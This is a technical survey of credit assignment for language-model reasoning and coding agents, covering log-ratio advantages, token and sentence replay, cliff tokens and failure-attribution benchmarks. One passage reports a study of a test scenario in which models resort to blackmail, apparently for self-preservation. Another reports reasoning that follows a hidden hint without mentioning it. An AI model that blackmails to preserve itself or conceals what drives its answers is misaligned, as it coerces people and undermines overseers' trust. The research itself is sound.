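An optimal policy with a weak penalty would also hardly ever fail on this problem. At β = 0.1, it would fail about once in 51,000 attempts, while the reference model fails 30% of the time. If a model trained with such a penalty often fails at problems that its reference model often solves, it isn't optimal, and the derivation doesn't apply to it.

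### Progress advantage

Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, applied the log ratio to agents and called it *progress advantage*. They prove that the identity still holds when the environment responds at random, because Q already averages over the possible responses. An ideal log ratio therefore doesn't penalize an action for bad luck, such as a website being down. As a result, the log ratios of a failed run no longer add up to −V\*(h₀)/β, because luck accounts for part of the loss.

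Oh and colleagues score a run by giving its full text to both models, calculating a log ratio for every token the agent wrote, and combining these ratios into one number per step. They predict that the step with the lowest number is the decisive error. They tested this on Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs by teams of agents, in which annotators marked the earliest error that caused each failure. GPT-4o produced all the runs, and the tasks involved browsing websites and working with files.

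The main comparison was with AgenTracer, a judge that was trained on 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps and reasons in words before it names a step. Oh and colleagues describe the task as notably challenging for ready-made reward models and hard even for AgenTracer. Progress advantage had about the same step accuracy as AgenTracer on the runs by hand-crafted teams, though it had no training on labelled failures. This is the most direct evidence that log ratios can help locate errors, but it is based on agreement with annotators. Nobody restarted these runs to check whether the chance of success fell at the chosen step.

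The result is also hard to explain with the theory, because GPT-4o wrote the text while the log ratios came from small open models such as Gemma 4. Under the derivation's assumptions, Gemma's log ratios would describe how well its reference model could have continued from each point. They contain no information about GPT-4o's ability to recover. They may still indicate steps that a well-trained agent would avoid. In that case, progress advantage would be less like a value function than like a judge that gives no reasons.

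Oh and colleagues kept only the last 16,384 tokens of logs longer than that, so the method can't select a mistake near the beginning of a very long run. They also tried several ways of combining the token scores, such as taking the mean or the lowest, and used the best for each task, but only the sum follows from the derivation. Taking the mean makes a long step with one terrible decision look harmless, while summing can make a long step look bad because many tiny losses add up.

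Choosing the best combination for each setting also makes the results look better. When Oh and colleagues used progress advantage to predict whether runs would succeed, it ranked 1.62 on average among eight methods with the best combination for each setting, and 3.75 with one fixed combination. The fixed version still came second overall, behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 used as a judge.

Those predictions are mixed evidence about what the log ratio measures. On 50 airline customer-service tasks, progress advantage ranked a successful run above a failed one 78% of the time on average, compared with 64% for the Claude judge. On 114 retail tasks, the judge did better, with 82% compared with 67% for progress advantage. In the airline runs, the scores of successes and failures differed from the start. The agents may have made their mistakes early, but the score may also have responded to the kind of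 request, which a true advantage should not do. In the retail runs, the two groups had similar scores until the very end.

### The wrong reference model

Companies seldom publish the version of a model from just before reinforcement learning. For most of their model families, Oh and colleagues therefore used the *base model*, which has learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. Writing π_SFT for the intermediate version that has learned from example answers, the log ratio then has two parts:

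log (π/π_base) = log (π/π_SFT) + log (π_SFT/π_base)

If reinforcement learning started from π_SFT, only the first part belongs in the derivation. The second part reflects what the model learned from examples, including the format of tool calls and a polite tone. In one airline run, progress advantage gave positive scores to correct tool calls that had scored low under the trained model's own probabilities. Oh and colleagues interpret the positive scores as a response to progress towards the goal, but they could also come from the second part, since a base model has had much less training on the format.

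They measured how much a wrong reference worsens selection by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on two puzzle games, so that they knew the true reference. The model made 128 attempts at each of 64 new puzzles, and they used progress advantage to select one attempt per puzzle. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes and every move has a predictable effect, selection with the true reference found a successful attempt for every puzzle. With the base model as the reference, selection was only 4.1 points better than random. Averaging the weights of the base and final models to form a reference recovered about 60% of the difference between these two results.

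In FrozenLake, where a move goes as intended only 80% of the time, all three references helped by similar amounts but fell far short of a perfect choice. These tests show that the reference can matter a lot, but they test only selection, so they don't show whether the lowest score within a failed attempt fell on the fatal move.

### Probabilities with and without the answer

*OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) derives token values by comparing two probabilities for each token from the same model, one with the ordinary prompt and one with the correct answer added. A token that becomes more likely when the answer is included counts as evidence of success.

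OPPO uses this evidence in TPPO's rule for updating the odds of success, which compares a token's probability in successful and failed continuations. It approximates the first probability with that of the model given the answer, and the second with that of the model without it. The starting odds come from the fraction of eight attempts at the problem that succeeded. OPPO needs no critic or extra rollouts.

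The second substitution causes an error even if the first is perfect. Without the answer, the model produces a mixture of successes and failures. By Bayes' rule, the ratio is then V(hₜ)/V(hₜ₋₁), the factor by which the probability of success changes, but OPPO applies it to the odds. In the five-step example, the estimates after the first four steps would be 0.71, 0.50, 0.48 and 0.14, while the true values are 0.72, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.05, so the largest drop would appear at step 4 instead of step 2. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is worst near a value of one half, where the outcome is most uncertain.

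On 500 solutions to MATH problems, the estimates had a Brier score of 0.071 a quarter of the way through and 0.042 at the end. With a 32-billion-parameter model making the estimates instead of the 4-billion-parameter policy, the scores fell to 0.054 and 0.028. But these scores compare each estimate with the solution's final outcome, not with the success rate of continuations from the same prefix. The starting estimate alone could explain much of the accuracy, because it already reflects the problem's difficulty and, in training, includes the result of the attempt being scored.

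The training results are a reason to distrust the direction of the changes in OPPO's estimate. Li and colleagues override the sign of every token's advantage, making it positive in outputs that did better than the group's average and negative in those that did worse. With this override, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 49.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 46.4% for GRPO and 43.0% for OPPO with the original signs. Li and colleagues explain that a token in a wrong solution can look good merely because it is associated with the correct answer. Training with the override therefore used only the sizes of the changes, and a large change can be either a rise or a fall in the estimate.

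### When fine-tuning changes only a small part of the model

Many developers save memory with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices called an adapter. *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) argues that this makes credit based on output probabilities unreliable. An adapter can change the model only in limited ways, so the log ratios stay small. Many methods then rescale the scores within each output to sum to one. If a small constant added for numerical stability dominates the scores, every token gets nearly the same weight. Otherwise, rescaling can magnify trivial differences until a few positions get almost all the credit, whatever the task.

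Lafuente-Mercado tested this by training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with LoRA on MATH problems. Weights based on the absolute log ratio were as concentrated as if 5.5% of the tokens shared the credit equally, or 22 tokens in a 400-token solution. ARCA instead weights each token by how much the LoRA adapter changes the model's internal activations at that token, which raised the equivalent share to 33%.

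Concentration doesn't show that the weights are wrong. If one bad substitution ruined a solution, correct blame would also fall on very few tokens. Lafuente-Mercado did not check whether the favoured positions contained errors. The experiment also didn't train the full model for comparison, so it can't show that LoRA caused the concentration. Small log ratios are not a problem in themselves, since dividing them all by 100 doesn't change which is lowest. The more serious worry is that an adapter may be unable to represent the optimal policy.

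The training results are inconclusive. Equal weights gave the best accuracy, 62.0%, compared with 59.0% for ARCA and 56.5% for the absolute log ratio. Each figure comes from one training run and 200 test problems, and the choice of problems alone gives it a standard error of about 3.5 points.

### Tokens that move against their reward

GRPO gives every token in an output the same credit, positive if the output succeeded and negative if it failed. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* reports that nearly half of the tokens move against their credit in a single training step, becoming less likely in successful outputs or more likely in failed ones. The share of tokens that become more likely is very similar in successful and failed outputs.

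This *token flipping* happens because all tokens share the same network weights. To a first approximation, the change in token j's log-probability is proportional to

Aⱼ‖gⱼ‖² + Σ Aₖ⟨gⱼ, gₖ⟩

where the sum runs over the other tokens k in the batch. Aⱼ is the token's own advantage, and gⱼ is the direction in which the weights must move to make it more likely. The second term can outweigh the first. It is largest between two occurrences of the same word when the model was unsure of both. In the study's approximation, one factor in this influence is (1 − pⱼ)(1 − pₖ), where the p's are the probabilities that the model gave the word in the two places. The factor is 0.25 if both are 0.5 and only 0.0001 if both are 0.99.

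A correct set-up in a failed solution has a positive advantage, so its probability should rise even though the output earned no reward. Flipping is therefore not evidence against log ratios as such. The gap in measured value between tokens that became more likely and those that became less likely supports this interpretation, but is so small that the study plots it in thousandths. For one token with a value near 0.5, even sampling 256 continuations on each side leaves a standard error of about 0.044. The gap also shrank, and sometimes reversed, in batches where nearly all the outputs were right or nearly all were wrong.

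The influence between tokens is the larger problem in interpreting log ratios. The word "therefore" may have become less likely in one solution because it appeared in failed solutions to other problems. A single training step can't show how much of this averages out over a full run. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked token scores throughout DPO training and found limited overlap between the fifth of tokens with the largest log ratios earlier in training and the top fifth at the end, so which tokens look important depends partly on when training stopped.

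### Testing whether the trained model is optimal

In practice, the reference model is often the wrong one, but developers who keep their checkpoints can correct that. The assumption that the model is optimal is more likely to fail in ordinary trained models, because training ends after a limited number of updates and tokens interfere with one another along the way. The token-flipping experiments also used no penalty, so they had no β for the derivation.

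Oh and colleagues argue that methods without an explicit penalty still qualify, because they limit how far each update can change a token's probability. They prove that a policy trained within such limits stays close to its reference. But closeness doesn't make a policy optimal, since a policy that was never updated is also close to its reference. Oh and colleagues concede that near-optimality is "barely falsifiable" for public models, because their training records are usually incomplete.

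Developers who know the true reference, the penalty and the reward could test whether the policy is optimal without sampling any continuations. If it is, then by the formula for the sum of the log ratios, all failed solutions to the same problem should have the same total, −V\*(h₀)/β, and every correct solution should have a total higher by 1/β, which is 10 if β is 0.1. If the totals vary widely among the failed solutions, the policy isn't optimal, and the log ratios of individual steps aren't the advantages given by the derivation.

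A model could pass this test approximately and still divide the total wrongly among the steps. One could check the division by sampling continuations from the *reference* model before and after each step, then comparing the log ratio predicted from their success rates with the actual one. Finding out whether the log ratio helps identify the step to blame requires a separate test, which uses continuations from the policy that wrote the failed output to measure how often the step with the lowest score also has the largest drop in measured value.

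## Replaying single tokens: when credit is mostly noise

Researchers can test a learned score against continuations sampled from the policy, but some skip the score and use the continuations to assign blame. They cut an output at a token, substitute another token, sample continuations of both versions and compare how often each succeeds. This requires only the policy and a way to check answers. But most tokens change the chance of success very little, and measuring a small change takes a great many continuations.

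Substitution doesn't measure quite the same thing as the value drop. Suppose the policy writes a certain token with probability π. Let V₁ be the value after that token and V₀ the average value after the other tokens the policy might have written there. The value before the choice is the weighted average of the two, so the drop is

V(before) − V₁ = (1 − π)(V₀ − V₁)

Replacing a token with one drawn from the policy's other choices measures V₀ − V₁, the gap in success rate between the alternatives and the original token. Writing the original token lowers the value by only a fraction of this gap. If the policy writes a token 90% of the time and the alternatives would succeed 50 percentage points more often, writing the token lowers the value by 5 points. No token can lower the value by more than the probability that the policy would have written something else.

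### Critical and pivotal tokens

In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) sampled 64 continuations after every token in 200 failed solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. They called a token *critical* if it was the first where no continuation succeeded and the success rate stayed below 5% for every later token. In their example, the word "owed" makes a solution almost certain to fail, when it would probably have succeeded with "paid".

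They found a critical token in 199 of the 200 solutions, but this was almost guaranteed, because the value of a failed solution always ends at 0. In a more informative second test, they went back to just before the critical token, barred the model from writing it and let the model continue. About 30% of single attempts then succeeded, which means many of these tokens were real turning points.

Critical tokens are often not the errors that people mark. The two differed in 65% of the GSM8K solutions and 87% of the MATH solutions. In the MATH solutions, the critical token came before the marked error 56 times and after it 31 times.

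The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a Microsoft language model, calls a token *pivotal* if it sharply raises or lowers the measured value. In one example, GPT-4o begins a MATH problem with a 31% chance of success, and the value after each token is estimated from 529 continuations. The word "negative", which the model had a 31% chance of writing, makes success likely. Later the model writes "(a)", which had a 12% chance, and the value falls again. Both tokens change the value by at least 0.2, while many less probable tokens make little difference.

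Pivotal tokens are often not mistakes either. In another example, the model can clear the fractions in an equation by cross-multiplying or by multiplying both sides by each denominator in turn. Both methods are valid, but this model succeeds more often when it cross-multiplies.

To save computation, the Phi-4 method compares the values at the two ends of a stretch of text and splits the stretch only if they differ enough. This can miss a fall in value followed by a recovery within the stretch, because the two cancel.

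### Sentences instead of tokens

Testing every sentence in a solution takes less compute than testing every token, because there are far fewer sentences. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 solutions, averaging 144 sentences each, by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They sampled 100 continuations from the start of each sentence and compared the final answers with those from continuations that kept the sentence. Among the resampled continuations, they counted only those whose first sentence differed in meaning from the original, because a paraphrase doesn't test whether the sentence matters.

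Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered earlier work had more influence than calculations. In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first works toward 20, counting four binary digits for each base-16 digit, and the solution's measured value declines from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 the model starts converting the number to decimal, and the value jumps. The conversion eventually leads to the correct answer, which is 19 rather than 20 because the first binary digit would be a zero. Forcing the model to answer right after sentence 13 hides the sentence's importance, since the model hasn't yet done the calculation.

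Bogdan and colleagues measured a sentence's influence as the KL divergence between the two sets of answers. This measure is never negative, so noise raises it on average. With two equally likely answers and 100 continuations in each set, a sentence with no effect would score about 0.01.

If a sentence is deleted, the model may still express the same idea later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) resampled until the idea no longer appeared, then compared only those continuations. It applied this method to a test scenario in which models resort to blackmail, apparently to preserve themselves. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts and had almost no effect on the decision. Planning sentences were harder to remove and had a larger effect on it.

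Some influences on a model's output are spread over many steps. Macar and colleagues gave a model 40 multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied longer and longer portions of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually instead of jumping at one sentence. A search for the decisive step in such an output would still return one, even though many steps contributed to the wrong answer.

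### How many continuations a drop requires

Let K be the number of continuations on each side of a token, and p the success rate. If the rates on the two sides are similar, the standard error of their difference is about

√(2p(1 − p)/K)

For a drop of size d to be two standard errors from zero, K must be about 8p(1 − p)/d², or 2/d² at p = 0.5.

| True drop | Continuations needed on each side |
|---|---|
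| 0.30 | 22 |
| 0.20 | 50 |
| 0.10 | 200 |
| 0.05 | 800 |
| 0.01 | 20,000 |

These figures understate how many continuations are needed. With this many, the measured drop falls short of two standard errors about half the time. Detecting the drop 80% of the time takes about twice as many continuations. Searching a whole output also produces false alarms: even if the value never changed over 1,000 tokens, about 23 of them would appear to lower it by more than two standard errors.

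In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) calculate how much sampling it takes to test every token. With K continuations per token and an average continuation length of T/2 tokens, testing a solution of T tokens requires sampling about KT²/2 tokens. At 64 continuations per token, that is 32 million tokens for a 1,000-token solution, and it would be 17 billion for one of DeepSeek-R1's 23,000-token solutions to an AIME problem. Ko and colleagues used 4,047 hours on A100 graphics processors for 1,610 solutions from small models.

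The noise is smaller when the value is near 0 or 1, but large drops are then either impossible or rare. No token can lower the chance of success by more than 0.05 if the value is already 0.05. A large drop from 0.98 is possible and easy to detect, but it is rare because the value is an average over what the policy might write next. The next token has at most a 4% chance of taking the value from 0.98 to 0.5 or below. The Phi-4 search therefore uses only problems with a success rate between 0.2 and 0.8, and Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that their model solved 25% to 75% of the time.

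### False cliffs

Ko and colleagues tried to separate real drops from noise. They define a *cliff token* as one at which the measured value falls by more than 0.1 plus 1.645 standard errors. With 64 continuations, a drop must be at least 0.18 to qualify. They tested seven models of up to 8 billion parameters on three sets of maths problems and found 709 cliff tokens. These appeared in 358 of the 1,610 solutions (22%), and about a third of those solutions still reached the right answer. When they raised the base threshold from 0.1 to 0.4, only 80 cliff tokens remained.

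Many of the 709 cliffs must be false alarms. Ko and colleagues call a cliff *deterministic* if the model was at least 99% certain to write that token, and they treat these cliffs as a distinct kind of failure. But a token this probable can lower the value by at most 0.01. Their sampling settings also discard unlikely tokens, so the continuations that start just before a deterministic cliff all begin with that same token. They therefore come from the same distribution as the continuations that start just after it, and any difference between the two sets is noise. Deterministic cliffs make up about 29% of all cliffs and nearly half of the cliffs in Qwen3-8B's solutions.

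When the value is 0.5, a token with no effect passes the test about once in 300 tries. The search covers so many tokens that many false alarms are plausible.

Ko and colleagues found a similar pattern when they drew new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff in each solution. Weighted by the number of solutions, their results give an average drop of 0.23 in failed solutions, so many of those cliffs are real. In successful solutions the average drop was only 0.11, although each of these tokens had originally shown a drop of at least 0.18. For nine successful MATH500 solutions by Qwen3-4B, the average was 0.01. Some shrinkage is inevitable when tokens are selected for their large measured drops.

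Ko and colleagues also compared estimates four tokens apart instead of at every token, and this detected only 41% of the cliffs. They explain that the value can fall and recover within four tokens. An estimate that is too low by chance at one position produces the same fall and recovery.

Comparing the best and worst of several tokens exaggerates differences in the same way. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 500 positions where Qwen3-1.7B was especially uncertain about the next token. The researchers sampled 128 continuations for every candidate with at least a 1% probability, about 350,000 in all. The measured values of the best and worst candidates differed by 7.3 points on average. But noise alone would produce an average gap of about 10 points between the best and worst of five candidates that all had a true value of 0.5, and about 6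 points if that value were 0.9.

Some of the variation is real. Yang and colleagues simulated candidates of equal value 5,000 times and always got less variation than they had measured. But the evidence for individual pairs is usually weak. Among pairs whose measured values differed, they could be at least 90% confident about which token was better in only 26.2%.

At some positions, the choice of token hardly affects success, even when the model strongly favours some tokens over others. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B strongly favours certain first tokens on GSM8K, but its success rate is nearly the same whichever of the 20 most likely tokens comes first.

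### Running the same replay twice

Most replay methods, including VinePPO, feed the prefix back into the model as text and assume that this recreates the model's original state. But recomputing the intermediate results that the model stored for each token gives slightly different numbers, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions can vary. The order depends on what else the machine is processing, and on whether the model processes the prefix all at once or generates it token by token. If two tokens are almost tied, these small differences can change which one comes next, and then everything after it.

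In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) measured how much this affects token credit on GSM8K problems. The experiment used low-margin tokens, where the most likely choice was less than about 2.7 times as likely as the runner-up. A token's credit was its success rate minus that of the best alternative, with each rate usually estimated from four continuations.

Matteson estimated each token's credit three times with the same random seeds. The first pass resumed from the stored results. The second repeated the first exactly, and the disagreement between the two is the *replica floor*. For the third, Matteson cleared the stored results and fed the text back in.

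For tokens with a nonzero estimate in at least one pass, the table shows how often the estimate's sign (positive, zero or negative) differed from its sign in the first pass. The overlap columns cover tokens selected for large effects.

| Model | Continuations per option | Differs: exact repeat | Differs: re-fed text | Overlap: exact repeat | Overlap: re-fed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 15.1% | 33.8% | 0.84 | 0.68 |
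| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 10.4% | 35.7% | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 23.0% | 36.8% | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, always taking the likeliest token | 1 | 13.8% | 40.2% | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO | 4 | 9.1% | 35.4% | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Phi-4-mini | 4 | 20.8% | 48.6% | 0.63 | 0.34 |

Identical repeats disagreed on 9% to 23% of the estimates, and re-feeding the text raised that disagreement by 14 to 28 percentage points. Part of the increase comes from counting tokens whose estimate was nonzero only after re-feeding. Among tokens with a nonzero estimate in the first pass, re-feeding added 7 to 21 points.

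Most of the changes were to or from zero. With four continuations per option, one different outcome can change an estimate from 0.25 to 0. Re-feeding changed a token's estimate from helpful to harmful, or the reverse, in at most 6.2% of cases. In the main experiment, it shifted the average estimate by −0.011, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Methods that average over many tokens are therefore largely unaffected.

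Methods that pick out individual tokens are not. Matteson imitated them by selecting every token with an estimated effect of at least 0.5 in either direction. The overlap between two selections (the number of tokens in both divided by the number in either) ranged from 0.34 to 0.90 after re-feeding and from 0.63 to 0.96 for exact repeats. Whenever two selections disagreed about a token, at least one of its two estimates was no further from the cut-off than the amount a single continuation's outcome could shift it.

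*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) selects tokens on even less evidence. It marks a token in a correct solution as critical if every reasonable alternative leads to a wrong answer, and it checks each alternative with a single continuation that always takes the most likely token. Matteson tested continuations of this kind, which have no randomness from sampling, and re-feeding still changed 40.2% of the estimates.

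*Batch-invariant* software removes the disagreement by adding numbers in the same order regardless of what else the machine is processing. Matteson reran ten problems with it, and all three passes gave identical estimates for all 395 tokens, so rounding explains the whole effect in that setting.

### Repeatable but still inaccurate

Batch-invariant software makes an estimate repeatable but not more accurate. Matteson's passes shared random seeds, so with identical arithmetic they produce the same few continuations and repeat the same sampling error.

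Suppose solutions succeed 60% of the time with the original token and 40% with the alternative. An estimate of this difference from four continuations of each has the wrong sign 17% of the time and is exactly zero 23% of the time. Batch-invariant software would reproduce these wrong estimates exactly. Two estimates with different seeds would disagree in sign (positive, negative or zero) 56% of the time, even with no rounding differences.

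Re-feeding the text therefore seems to act much like a partial change of seed. It produces a different estimate, but the near-zero average shift suggests the new estimate is no more biased than the old one. Matteson never repeated the re-feeding pass, so we don't know how much the estimates vary from one pass to the next.

Zhang recommends that replay studies report which hidden states and random seeds they restore, and that they repeat nominally identical branches to measure the replica floor. A floor measured with the same seeds understates the uncertainty in an estimate because it leaves out most of the sampling noise. Repeating the measurement with new seeds would include that noise.

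### When token credit carries a signal

In a single output, replay is most reliable at the few tokens where the policy had a real alternative and the value falls by about 0.3 or more. Even there, the size of the drop should be estimated from new continuations, not the ones used to pick out the token. For an ordinary token that changes the value by 0.01 or 0.02, an estimate from four or eight continuations is almost entirely noise.

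Pooling samples from neighbouring tokens can reduce the noise. *Forking Fast* (2026) describes outcome probabilities that stay flat or drift slowly over long stretches of text, then change suddenly, sometimes after one token. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) looks for such changes by fitting a statistical model to the whole curve of outcome probabilities instead of comparing each token only with the one before. If the value is flat for 50 tokens on each side of a sudden drop, ten continuations from each token give 500 per side. When the value is near 0.5, this reduces the standard error of the estimated drop from 0.22 to 0.03.

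Researchers can also combine evidence across outputs. Macar and colleagues studied how a model decides whether to invite a job applicant to an interview. They generated 500 chains of reasoning for each version of a résumé, sampled only one continuation from each sentence and grouped similar sentences. One continuation gives almost no information about the effect of a single sentence, but the average effect for a group of 2,000 sentences would have a standard error of about 0.016. Sentences that described the applicant as overqualified, for example, reliably made rejection more likely.

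Small differences between tokens can be useful in the same way. Yang and colleagues trained a simple probe on the model's internal activations to predict which candidate tokens had higher values. When the probe chose the token at up to 64 uncertain positions per solution, the success rate rose from 50.2% to 54.5% (95% confidence interval for the gain: 0.6 to 8.3 points). But similar probes scored only about 58% at ranking pairs of candidates whose measured values differed by at least 8 points, where guessing scores 50%.

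## Coding agents: restarting a failed run to find where it was lost

A coding agent's run has far fewer places to test than a mathematical solution of several thousand tokens. The agent may take 60 steps to fix a bug, and in each step it writes a short thought, runs a command and reads the result. One step can also change the chance of success much more than a single token usually does.

*Failure attribution* is the search for the step that made a run fail. Most work on it compares a judge's answer with a step that a person marked or an error that the researchers planted. Neither comparison measures how the agent's chance of success changed.

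### Steps that people marked

The best-known benchmark is Who&When, published in 2025, whose labelled failures Oh and colleagues used to test progress advantage. Its annotators marked the step and the agent responsible for each error. Runs by automatically assembled teams average 9 steps, and those by hand-crafted teams average 29. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, could name the marked step. They were right in 43% to 52% of the short logs and 25% to 39% of the long ones. Every percentage for the long logs is a multiple of 1/28, so the test probably used only 28 of them, too few for the differences between models to mean much.

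Zheng and colleagues also trained linear probes on the activations of small open models. The probes found the marked step in 37% to 48% of short logs, while the same models' written answers were right at most 24% of the time. They concluded that the models contain information about the error that their written answers don't express. But the probes were trained on labelled runs and the written answers came from prompting alone, so part of the gap may come from the probes learning where annotators tend to put labels.

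Expert annotators don't fully agree on where a run went wrong. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experts labeled 220 failed runs from three agent systems. Before any discussion, their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step.

The labels also depend on the rule that the annotators follow. Suppose one agent invents a fact and, two steps later, a fact-checking agent lets it through. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the run could still have recovered until then. Someone who looks for the first false statement would blame the first agent.

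 The paper argues that a failure often has several plausible causes, and that judges score badly largely because existing benchmarks accept only one answer.

Missing information lowers the scores too. The Who&When logs contain each agent's outputs but not its inputs, and Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the cases a developer couldn't reliably find the error from such a log. On their own benchmark, adding the inputs and a description of the system raised a judge's step accuracy from 17% to 30%. Letting the judge rerun the system from the steps it flagged raised accuracy only to 33%.

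### Errors that researchers planted

*Who&When Pro*, a much larger successor from 2026, avoids disputes between annotators by planting the error. Its pipeline exactly replays the start of a successful run and then introduces an error at the next step, which produced 12,326 failed runs where the faulty step is known. The planted error appears to have changed the outcome, but one successful run and one failed run are weak evidence that it lowered the value. An agent that succeeds half the time from some point will also fail half the time after a harmless change.

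Planting an error also leaves traces in the text. The pipeline adds an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then lets the run continue (Xu and Gao, 2026, *Auditing Failure Attribution*). Xu and Gao trained a simple word-frequency classifier to score each step without access to the task or any other step. It identified the planted step in all 311 runs by an agent that plays text games, and in 95% of 3,276 runs from another system. The classifier can't detect that a step contradicts an earlier one, so it must rely on the wording of the planted steps.

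The text-game runs contain an even simpler clue. The recorded reasoning stops after the planted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, which were not trained on these labels, found it in 56% to 59% of runs. Small judges that Xu and Gao trained on the labels found it in at least 99.7% of runs, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when more reasoning followed the error. The judges without that training lost at most 9 points.

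High scores on planted errors may therefore not carry over to natural ones. On AFTraj, a benchmark with both kinds, a classifier that reads one turn at a time scored 66% on planted errors, compared with GPT-4.1's 48%, but only 20% on natural ones, compared with GPT-4.1's 55%. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained scorer that located 91% of the errors in Who&When Pro, but only 45% and 33% of those in the short and long logs of Who&When. Part of that gap is due to training data, because Jin and colleagues trained the scorer on other runs from Who&When Pro when testing it on that benchmark, but on a separate dataset when testing it on Who&When.

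Judges also identify the type of an error more easily than its location. *VERSE* (2026) reports a test on 1,354 runs, each with one planted fault. The judge's first choice for the type of fault was right 62% of the time. The judge named the exact step 37% of the time and came within one step 57% of the time. Some of the near misses are hardly mistakes. For example, when the fault was a deleted edit, the judge usually named the message just after the gap.

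### Rebuilding the machine at every step

Shen and colleagues restarted failed runs from many intermediate steps and counted how often the agent succeeded. They used these results as their reference instead of labels or planted errors. Their curves therefore consist of measured values, and the study did not test any learned value function.

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from software projects on GitHub. An agent that used Qwen3.6-27B attempted 150 tasks eight times each, with at most 100 steps per attempt. It solved 77 every time and never solved 28. As in the token experiments, results at those extremes reveal little, so Shen and colleagues chose failed runs from the 21 tasks the agent solved two to six times.

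To restart a run at step 20, the researchers open a fresh container, an isolated copy of the original machine, and rerun the first 20 recorded commands. After each command, they compare its output and the changed files with the record, ignoring details such as timestamps. If anything else differs, they discard the whole run. About three quarters of the runs passed this check, leaving 47 failed runs to restart. The agent then receives the recorded messages, with nothing added, and continues with a new random seed and however many steps it has left. The researchers use the task's own tests to check whether it succeeded. The rounding differences that disturb token replays matter less here, because the new seeds already make every continuation different.

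Restarting from every step 32 times would take thousands of continuations per run, so the search concentrates on the places where the value seems to change:

1. Run eight continuations from every fifth step up to step 50, and from every tenth step after that.
2. Where the success rate falls by at least 0.25 between neighbouring checkpoints, test the midpoint, and keep halving the interval until the drop lies between two consecutive steps.
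3. Raise the number of continuations to 32 on both sides of the largest drop.
4. Find the point of no return, using 24 continuations per step.
5. Run at least 16 continuations before and after each step that a judge has marked.

This took 331 continuations per run on average and 15,576 in total.

The *point of no return* is the earliest step from which the value stays below 0.15, with 95% confidence at each step tested. Twenty-four straight failures are enough to show that a step's value is below 0.15, because they put the upper confidence limit at about 0.10. A single success in 24 raises that limit above 0.15. All 47 runs had a point of no return. In two of them it was step 0, before the agent had done anything, although the agent had solved each task in two of its eight original attempts. Those successes were probably lucky, and the two runs had little value to lose.

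### Cliffs and erosion

Some runs lose most of their value at one step and others lose it gradually. To tell them apart, Shen and colleagues first fit a curve that never rises to the measured values, because random ups and downs would otherwise look like extra losses. They then calculate

C = largest drop / sum of all drops

A run is a *cliff* if C is at least 0.5 and an *erosion* otherwise. Of the 47 failures, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosions. The opening five-step example would count as a cliff, since its largest drop accounts for about 58% of the loss after smoothing.

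One cliff occurred in a task about the spacing of figures in the plotting library Matplotlib. After the agent confirmed the bug and read the relevant class, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded. At step 6 it searched for a different class, believing the spacing had to be fixed there, and none of 32 continuations from that point succeeded. The search command itself was harmless, and Shen and colleagues attribute the fall to the agent's commitment to a wrong idea. They learned this by reading the agent's thoughts, since the success rates show only where the fall occurred.

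In one erosion, on a task from the algebra library SymPy, the agent spent about twenty steps pursuing the theory that a particular function was producing invalid numbers. Six of eight continuations from step 5 succeeded, as did 20 of 32 from step 7. The run reached its point of no return at step 28. The largest single drop in the chance of success was only a fifth of the total loss, so calling that step the cause would leave most of the failure unexplained.

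The decisive step usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit to the code. Most decisive steps (81%) only read something, so looking for the first bad edit would miss most of these failures. Reading isn't especially dangerous, though, since 75% of all steps only read something.

### What judges marked

Four OpenAI models read each failed run and marked its earliest error. Claude Opus 5.5 and a human with a background in software engineering did the same for 30 of the runs. The table compares their answers with the measured curves. The last column counts the marked steps where the measured value did not fall, out of those with enough continuations to check.

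| Judge | Before the decisive step | At it | After it, before the point of no return | After the point of no return | "No mistake" | No measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 23 | 3 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 30 of 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 | 3 | 12 | 7 | 1 | 30 of 46 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 1 | 13 | 11 | 11 | 21 of 36 |
| o3 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 17 | 13 | 26 of 34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 11 | 9 of 12 |
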